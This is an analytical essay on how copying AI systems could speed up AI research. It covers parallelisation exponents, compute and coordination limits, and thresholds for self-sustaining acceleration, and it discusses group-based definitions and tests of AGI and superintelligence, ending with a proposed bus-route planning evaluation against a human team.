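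AI laboratories already run many copies of their systems at once. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents running at once is already in the tens of thousands. But an agent doesn't necessarily do as much as one researcher. It may be fixing a small bug or repeating a test, and many agents do work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

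### What a million copies add

Forecasters need a rule that turns a number of workers into an amount of progress. A common one is

output ∝ (N · s)^λ

where N is the number of workers, human or AI, s is how fast they work compared with a person, and λ is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. If λ is below 1, they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.

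If a field with 1,000 researchers gains a million AI copies, each as good and as fast as one researcher, its workforce becomes 1,001 times as large.

| λ | Effect of doubling the workforce | Effect of a million copies | Time for ten years' progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,001 times | under 4 days |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times | about 4 months |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 5.6 times | about 21 months |

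All three rows have the same date for human-level AI and the same number of copies. Their outcomes differ by a factor of almost 180, which is a larger gap than in most disagreements about dates.

The formula treats speed and numbers as interchangeable, but they usually aren't. If the original 1,000 researchers all thought 1,001 times as fast and never had to wait for anything, they would do the same work in 1/1,001 of the time, whatever the value of λ. A million additional researchers at normal speed would need a million useful things to do at the same time. Computing power that makes each copy faster is therefore more useful than the same power used to run extra copies, at least until the copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

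#### Why past growth doesn't reveal λ

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it can be written as

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to reach a given level of capability), L is research labour and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For growth to stay steady, the rise in L^λ has to keep pace with the rise in A^β. The ratio λ/β therefore equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1.

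That record fits λ = 1 with β = 1 and λ = 0.25 with β = 0.25 equally well. In the first case, a million copies immediately speed up research 1,001 times, but the speedup soon fades as ideas get harder to find. In the second, they speed it up 5.6 times, and the speedup fades much more slowly. The eventual gain in efficiency is the same in both cases, so someone planning for the next two years needs to know λ as well as its ratio to β.

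The ratio matters for a different question, whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms then allow more copies to run, so L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, so a ratio of about 1 lies on the boundary. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that estimates for several areas of AI fall on both sides of 1 and rest on weak data. Counts of papers, for example, miss ideas that laboratories borrow from other fields.

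*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let more AI researchers run on the same chips. Greater capability lets each AI researcher do more kinds of task but doesn't add researchers. A laboratory whose AI systems became more capable but not more efficient would have a workforce of fixed size, which can't sustain exponential growth in the paper's model.

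#### Ceilings on parallel work

With a constant λ, even a small one, enough workers could make research go arbitrarily fast. Amdahl's law, the formula for Yudkowsky's sped-up researchers, instead puts a limit on the speedup. Here the speedup comes from extra workers rather than faster thinking, and the part that can't be hurried consists of steps that depend on earlier steps. When 95 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, 20 workers finish about 10 times as fast as one, 1,000 workers finish 19.6 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast.

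In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that research has a ceiling of this kind at any given moment, but that the ceiling can rise. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line could raise the ceiling by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and he includes software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

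In his model, the scarcer input limits progress, whether that is researchers or the technology for using them together. If that technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has yet measured which of these cases is closest to the truth.

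AI systems that do research may well be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can share code and full records of experiments, and a new copy needs no training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of today's models make very similar mistakes, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

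The competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible mixes parallel and sequential work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimates that each gain of 1 per cent took people about 16 hours. Most of that time went on ideas that didn't work, and many agents could try those ideas at the same time. But the improvements came one after another, and a trick that helps an early version may be useless in a later one.

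METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and so far they have made only small contributions. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. That would come much closer to measuring λ than past growth rates do.

Using more agents costs more even when it saves time. Genewein and colleagues cite Toby Ord (2026) among researchers who study how agent teams trade speed against the total number of tokens. Under the λ rule, if λ is 0.5, finishing in half the time takes four times as many agents, each working half as long, so the job costs twice as much. If λ is 0.25, it takes 16 times as many agents and costs eight times as much. A company racing its competitors might pay the extra, but most customers would rather wait.

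### Experiments, chips and judgement

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers added a million AI researchers but no chips, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much computing for experiments as before, and even less after subtracting the computing needed to run the AI researchers.

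Whether this would stop rapid progress depends on how far clever planning can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate this substitution from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Researchers often describe the ability to choose good experiments as "taste". In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to find choosing ideas harder than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought coming up with ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be difficult. If they are right, a million copies of an AI system could make matters worse by producing far more proposals than anyone can check.

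Cunningham and colleagues combine these influences into one condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The condition is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

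They estimate the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability at about 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Based on engineers' reports about their own work, they put the actual gain at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product of the three figures is about 0.6, below the required 1.

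The calculation is useful, but the 9 per cent is uncertain. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's report on Mythos was about four. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a faster engineer may still have to wait for the same experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain has been rising lately. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

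The calculation also leaves out taste, or experimental judgement. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts, estimates that AI taste doubles every 4.6 points on the same index, or about 15 per cent per point. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, so its effect depends on how much of a laboratory's research spending goes on experiments that AI directs. If the share were half, taste would add about 7.5 per cent per point to the existing 9, for a total of about 16.5, just over the threshold. As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, AI directs far less than half of that spending today. When *TasteVal* puts its estimate into the AI Futures Project's model, the share of simulations in which improving taste alone leads to ever faster progress rises from 51 to 88 per cent.

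In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI fully automates AI research. They think rapid acceleration is likely but limited. Their model has four uncertain inputs: the initial speed-up, the returns to further research, the distance to the physical limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour (λ). They give about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress in that time.

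Progress can be fast even below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares the feedback from each improvement with the growing difficulty of the next. If each improvement leads to another that is 60 per cent as large, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5, so AI multiplies every human improvement by two and a half while staying below the threshold. A system may also pass the threshold well before anyone notices faster progress.

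### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a jump in AI capability would transform society quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people and organisations adopting those products. Adoption takes longest because firms have to change how they work, regulators have to approve new uses and staff have to learn what the tools get wrong. On this view, even AGI could have effects no larger than the internet's, and they could arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

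Evidence from businesses mostly supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Executives may not notice what their employees do with chatbots, and the survey covers years when the tools were much weaker. But if having one AI that can do a task were enough to change a firm, the effects should be easier to find by now.

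Their argument is weaker for AI laboratories. A laboratory can adopt its own tools the week it builds them, its work is mostly digital, and it rarely needs a regulator's permission to try a new training method. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while hospitals and building firms change little. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about most of the economy while Davidson and Houlden are right about the laboratories.

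An acceleration in the laboratories could also stall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a case in which the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly to sustain the acceleration. AI finishes the other tasks so fast that the human tasks take up more and more of the remaining effort, until they limit the speed of the whole field. Governments or companies might also slow development after an accident.

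### Why one person can mislead in both directions

An AI that matches one good researcher could speed up research far more than one extra colleague would, because it can be copied. In the example of 1,000 researchers, a million copies would compress ten years of progress into 21 months, even with λ at 0.25. An evaluator who tested one copy would find it no cleverer than the researchers already there.

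The opposite mistake is to forecast progress by multiplying that researcher's output by a million. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two years of analysis and design and eight of trials and approval. If AI researchers cut the two years to nothing, the drug would still take eight, so development would be only 1.25 times as fast. Better designs might also help by reducing the number of failed trials.

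A test of one worker can also overstate what AI would achieve inside an organisation. Experienced staff have the unwritten local knowledge that Hayek described, such as which supplier exaggerates or which instrument drifts on hot days. They know whose results they can rely on without checking. An AI that beats each of them in a separate exam has none of this knowledge on its first day, and if it replaces them all at once, nobody is left to ask. Its users may check everything it does, which takes up much of the time it saved. If people have to check or approve a fifth of the work at their usual pace, the organisation can't work more than five times as fast, however many copies it runs.

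These limits vary greatly by field. A mathematical proof needs no patients, permits or suppliers, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. One person's ability is therefore likely to be a large underestimate of what many copies could do in mathematics and much of programming, but is more likely to be an overestimate for running a hospital or a building site.

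## Definitions and tests that take a group as the unit

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by comparing AI with a group from the start. They then have to specify how many people are in the group, how long the group works, what tools it has and how well its members cooperate. Few definitions cover all of this, and very few tests use a real team of people.

### Ngo's (t,n)-AGI

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) to replace the yes-or-no question of whether AGI has arrived. On this scale, a t-AGI outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, and a 1-month AGI can found a startup or write an operating system. A 1-year AGI beats people at "basically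 everything".

Ngo confirmed in the comments that the time limit applies only to the people and that the AI can take any amount of time, so a system that takes a week to beat an expert's one-hour effort still counts. METR's time horizon also uses human working time, but it covers mostly software and measures whether the AI completes the task, not whether it does better than the expert.

In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes on METR's tasks. This roughly fits his guess as far as software is concerned, but software is a small part of "most cognitive tasks".

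Ngo added a second number, n, to describe superhuman systems. A (t,n)-AGI outperforms any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

Setting n to 1 doesn't quite give back the original scale, because a 1-hour AGI has to beat most experts, while a (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat every human being, including the world champion. The extension also doesn't specify how the group is organised, which matters more as n grows. Eight billion people working on one task without a plan would probably achieve less than a good research institute. If they can organise themselves as they like, they can leave most members idle and let the institute do the work, so a larger group never does worse than a smaller one.

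#### Can long projects be split up?

Some projects take people much longer than a year. Ngo's example is Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. He argues that such projects can "almost always be decomposed into subtasks" that don't require knowledge of the whole, though he grants that it often helps. If he is right, a 1-year AGI could finish almost any project, however long, by working through the parts.

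One commenter objected that in mathematics, finding the right way to break a problem into parts is often the hard part. The commenter thought that an AI that reasoned like an average mathematics undergraduate, but vastly faster than any human, would probably be a 1-year artificial mathematician, but doubted that it would be a 50-year one.

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports the objection. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s by proving part of a conjecture about elliptic curves. Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that this would be enough, but for most of the preceding three centuries nobody could have listed proving that part of the conjecture as a subtask. Ngo's claim is more plausible for projects that resemble earlier ones, such as a new dictionary, where the publisher already knows how to divide the work.

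Other commenters questioned whether time is a good measure of difficulty. One pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year, so an AI could do every existing job and still be unable to learn a new profession. Another compared two month-long tasks, summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser). The commenter expected the design task to be far harder for AI because it involves developing concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI won't become capable of all tasks of the same length at once, but he expects the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise predict.

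### Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI and ASI

Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with one person and ASI with a large group. They define AGI as about as intelligent as a single human, meaning the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level on Morris and colleagues' scale, but that level is much harder to reach because it compares AI with skilled adults rather than all people.

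Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem using only the technology and culture available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group and would also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The researchers chose such a high threshold partly to avoid drawing a precise line between individuals and groups, since one ASI might consist of millions of copies.

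They also specify how well the group is organised, which Ngo leaves open. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. Real groups seldom do that well, so an AI could outperform every existing institution and still not qualify as an ASI.

#### Why the technology stops at 2010

Better tools make people more capable, so if the experts could use whatever was available at the time of the test, each new AI model would raise the standard. They could even build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues say that ten years with 2010 technology wouldn't be enough to build an ASI. History supports this, since AI researchers had the ten years from 2010, with steadily improving chips, and by the end had got only as far as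 GPT-3.

Nobody can run this comparison, because it would require recruiting 30,000 experts who have forgotten everything since 2010. Evaluators would have to judge from past projects of about the right size, such as the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took about ten years to build. But much of that work was construction, and an AI can read about the results.

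A 2026 OpenAI policy document describes superintelligence as systems that can outperform the smartest people even when those people are assisted by AI, according to ITnews' *OpenAI (ChatGPT) заявила про початок ери суперінтелекту*. This is closer to the choice an employer will face than a comparison with people limited to 2010 software, because staff will use newer tools. But a system that qualifies one year could fail to qualify the next because people have acquired better AI assistants.

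#### The rejected "human obsolescence" definition

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a system that performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. This definition would not need to specify a date or a number of experts. They rejected it for two reasons. First, it could set the bar much higher, since people might go on adding something to very powerful systems for a long time. Second, the name wrongly suggests that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still have to direct an ASI towards results that humans find worthwhile.

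The result would also depend on how well people work with AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people often overruled an AI that outperformed them. If adding people to a system doesn't improve its performance, they may just be using the AI badly.

Genewein and colleagues also describe an AI that falls between their two definitions. It would perform at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, and would arguably be a form of superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute uses "AGI" for a very similar system, one that beats good professionals in every non-physical occupation. People who argue about when superintelligence will follow AGI may therefore be using both terms for the same kind of system.

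### Why person-years are not interchangeable

Multiplying people by years seems to put the two definitions of superintelligence on one scale. Ngo's group does 8 billion person-years of work. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, Google DeepMind's experts do 300,000 person-years. By this measure, Ngo's definition requires about 27,000 times as much work.

This would be a fair comparison only if people and time were interchangeable. If output instead rises in proportion to time but only with the power λ of the number of people, as in the rule for parallel research, a group's output is

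output ∝ n^λ · t

where n is the number of people and t is how long they work. The table treats everyone as equally skilled, although most of the 8 billion are not experts and many are children.

| λ | Output of 8 billion people in one year, relative to 30,000 people in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 times |
| 0.5 | 52 times |
| 0.25 | 2.3 times |
| 0.15 | 0.65 times |

Below a λ of about 0.18, the 30,000 experts achieve more than humanity does because they have ten times as long. Which standard is harder to meet therefore depends on the task. A system might outperform all of humanity working for one year, but not 30,000 experts working for ten, on a theory that needs ten years of results, each building on the last.

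Groups that put in the same number of person-years can't always do the same work. In a month, 120 psychologists put in ten person-years, but they can't finish a ten-year study of how children grow up. One observer working for ten years puts in the same total, but can't watch 120 polling stations on election night. A group definition therefore needs to give both the number of people and the time they have, and it should say what kind of work the group does.

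### Measures for networks of agents

Some researchers compare a group of AI agents with its own members instead of with people. Tomašev and colleagues say that a patchwork AGI, general intelligence spread over many limited agents, might have no clear moment of arrival, so they propose looking for "collective capability signatures". A network shows such a signature if it routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general intelligence.

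Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of the tasks that the best coalitions of agents can manage, how often new partnerships between agents produce new capabilities, and whether stable, closely connected clusters are forming. Because the change could be gradual, they would watch trends as well as set a threshold. If the network also included people, they would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work.

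A group's ability to solve tasks that no member can solve alone is a useful warning sign, but it depends on what "alone" means. A member that fails once might succeed with ten attempts or the network's whole budget. The sign could also disappear just as the network became more powerful, because adding a model that could do everything by itself would leave no task that only the group could solve.

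#### Coalitional skill games

Kalesha Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, points out that definitions of AGI usually concern an individual agent, while construction crews, ants and immune cells achieve things collectively. To describe such groups, she uses coalitional skill games, which come from the branch of game theory that deals with cooperation. Each player has certain skills and each task requires certain skills. A coalition can do a task only if its members have all the required skills between them. Its value is

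v(C) = Σ w(T)

where C is the coalition, w(T) is the reward for task T, and the sum covers every task that C can do.

Suppose there are four agents. P can search, Q can search and do statistics, R can write code, and S knows law. A news summary requires search and is worth 1. A sales forecast requires statistics and code and is worth 3. A contract check requires search and law and is worth 4. If everyone works alone, P and Q each write a summary and the other two can do nothing, so the total is 2. If all four form one team, they can do all three tasks, for a total of 8. If they split into two pairs, Q and R can do the forecast and a summary, while P and S can do the contract check and a summary, for a total of 9. Bullard's own example also leads to the conclusion that agents may do best in several well-chosen teams.

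*It's Not Whom You Know* (2019), a mathematical study of these games, calls a coalition "winning" if it can do the task and "minimal" if losing any one member would make it fail. For the forecast, the only minimal winning coalition is Q and R. In these terms, a task needs a group exactly when no player can do it alone. A collective capability signature is then a broad enough set of such tasks.

In the simplest version of the game, an agent either has a skill or lacks it, and a coalition uses every skill its members have. This leaves out most of what goes wrong in groups. Stasser and Titus's students, for example, had all the facts they needed between them but usually still chose the wrong candidate. Bullard suggests that researchers could add penalties to the game, such as one for safety risks.

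*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also accounts for the cost of communication. In its example, a developer can choose from a planner, a searcher, a coder, a critic and a security auditor. The best team for a research task leaves out the coder and the auditor and sends all messages through the planner, because more connections would cost more than they were worth.

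### OpenAI's "Organizations" level

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had an internal five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. At the top level, AI can "do the work of an organization". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI had gone, since no level has that name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that some people would call each level AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

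The fifth level is a rare case of a company using a group as a milestone, but the published description is too vague to test. The "organisation" could be a bakery with four employees or Toyota, and the description doesn't specify how well, how fast or how cheaply the AI has to work, or whether one system has to do everything.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the scale. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in Bloomberg that it was a work in progress and that the company might change it. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He also said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Business Standard still took OpenAI's definition of AGI from the company's Charter, which compares AI with humans at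 economically valuable work and doesn't mention organisations.

### Definitions by economic effect

AI can also be defined by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't require a choice between an individual and a group. Either one very capable system or millions of limited ones could meet it.

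Nobody can apply a definition based on a system's effects when the system is released. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects but have to define it by the system's properties, which are only weakly linked to those effects because so much depends on adoption. If two countries had identical AI systems and one banned their use, the systems would be transformative only in the other. They conclude that people can judge whether a system was AGI only in retrospect.

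They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which was impossible to miss and had immediate consequences. This contrast is a good reason not to expect the economy to change on a single day. But they also claim that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for safety, which goes too far if the announcement is based on a real test. A company deciding whether to release a system can't wait for economic statistics, because it needs to know beforehand what one copy, or a thousand, can do.

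### A test against a team of ten

Suppose a team of ten, made up of planners, data analysts, an accountant and a lawyer, spent four weeks redrawing a city's bus routes. They delivered a map, a timetable, a budget and a legal review. At 40 hours a week each, they worked 1,600 hours. If each hour cost $100 in wages and overheads, the plan cost $160,000. An evaluator could give AI the same project in five steps.

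1. Collect everything the team had when it started, including the brief, passenger counts, contracts, software and notes from interviews with drivers. Leave out everything the team produced later.
2. Decide how to score the plans before anyone sees one. A simulator can calculate journey times, and transport planners can rate the rest without knowing who made which plan.
3. Give one AI system $40,000 to spend on computing, and give ten copies $40,000 between them. Give a mixed team the same total, with $16,000 for 160 hours of work by two people and $24,000 for AI.
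4. Run each arrangement several times. Then repeat the whole test at $4,000 and $160,000, because the best arrangement may change with the budget.
5. Report quality, elapsed time and cost separately, next to the figures for the original team.

The results might look like this, with invented figures.

| Who made the plan | Quality (out of 100) | Elapsed time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 70 | 4 weeks | $160,000 |
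| One AI system | 58 | 5 days | $40,000 |
| Ten copies | 63 | 1 day | $40,000 |
| Two people with AI | 74 | 2 weeks | $40,000 |

A city would choose the mixed team if it had time to spare, or the ten copies if it needed a draft by the next day. Combining the columns into one score would hide this choice.

The same test could help settle the argument about decomposition. The evaluator could run the ten copies again and give them the original team's list of subtasks. If they scored 63 without the list and 72 with it, working out how to divide the project was a large part of what the people had contributed.

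#### Missing human teams

Tests that take a group as the unit are rare, mainly because human results are rare. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, notes that few benchmarks for agents have any baseline without AI. For its own human baseline, two people worked separately on each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the agent was compared with people who had AI help. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead.

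*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* takes its human results from published studies of groups, which avoids the cost of testing new teams. In one task, team members must combine their clues to work out who caused a car crash. Teams of people chose the right driver 93 per cent of the time. All the leading commercial models did so, but only five of seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) did. On three of six such tasks, every model tested succeeded every time. The paper warns that several of the human studies were small, and their tasks take hours at most, not weeks.

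*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares groups of AI agents directly with human teams, with five people rating all the ideas. Many of the studies of mixed teams listed in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) involve one person and one AI, often sorting objects into categories, so they can't show how ten people and several agents would share a month's work.

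Real teams also change as they work. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tries to simulate this in projects with an AI manager. In a data breach, for example, outside lawyers join partway through, and the manager has to balance quality, speed, cost and legal compliance. But language models score some of the results, and they may miss the same problems as the AI they are scoring.

#### Expense

Repeating the bus project with a new human team would cost another $160,000, and one team isn't enough. If the quality of human teams typically varies by 10 points either way, a single score of 70 could come from a poor team or a good one, depending on the day. Sixteen teams would reduce the typical error in the average to 2.5 points but would cost $2.56 million. AI runs can be much cheaper, so evaluators will usually know far more about how the AI's results vary than about how the human teams' results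 do.

The mixed team's score of 74 doesn't show that AI helped, because the same two people might have scored 75 without it. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) therefore compares a mixed team with both the people alone and the AI alone. To save money, its method repeats only some tasks without the AI or without the people. It spends more on comparisons whose results are hard to predict and less on those that are expensive to run. In a partly simulated test based on a chest X-ray study, the method gave the most accurate estimates at every budget too small to repeat everything. It works best when there are many similar tasks, which is rare with month-long projects.

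#### Credit and leaked answers

Even a clear win may not show which member of a group deserves the credit. In the skill games example, the sales forecast was worth 3 and needed both Q and R. Removing either one loses the whole 3, so each seems to have contributed 3, and their contributions add up to 6. An evaluator can run the bus project without the lawyer or without the AI, but the remaining members will reorganise, so the difference in results won't simply reflect what the missing member did.

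Finally, the evaluator has to choose a project that the AI hasn't read about. If the city published its new routes, a model may have learned them in training, and an agent with a search engine could find them in seconds. Changing the street names wouldn't disguise the map for long. A company's private project is safer, but few companies will hand over their contracts and internal messages. The evaluator could instead follow a new project from its first day and give the AI the same brief before anyone has an answer. This also avoids choosing only projects that people are known to have finished. However, the evaluator would have to wait four weeks for the human result and perhaps years to learn whether the buses ran on time.
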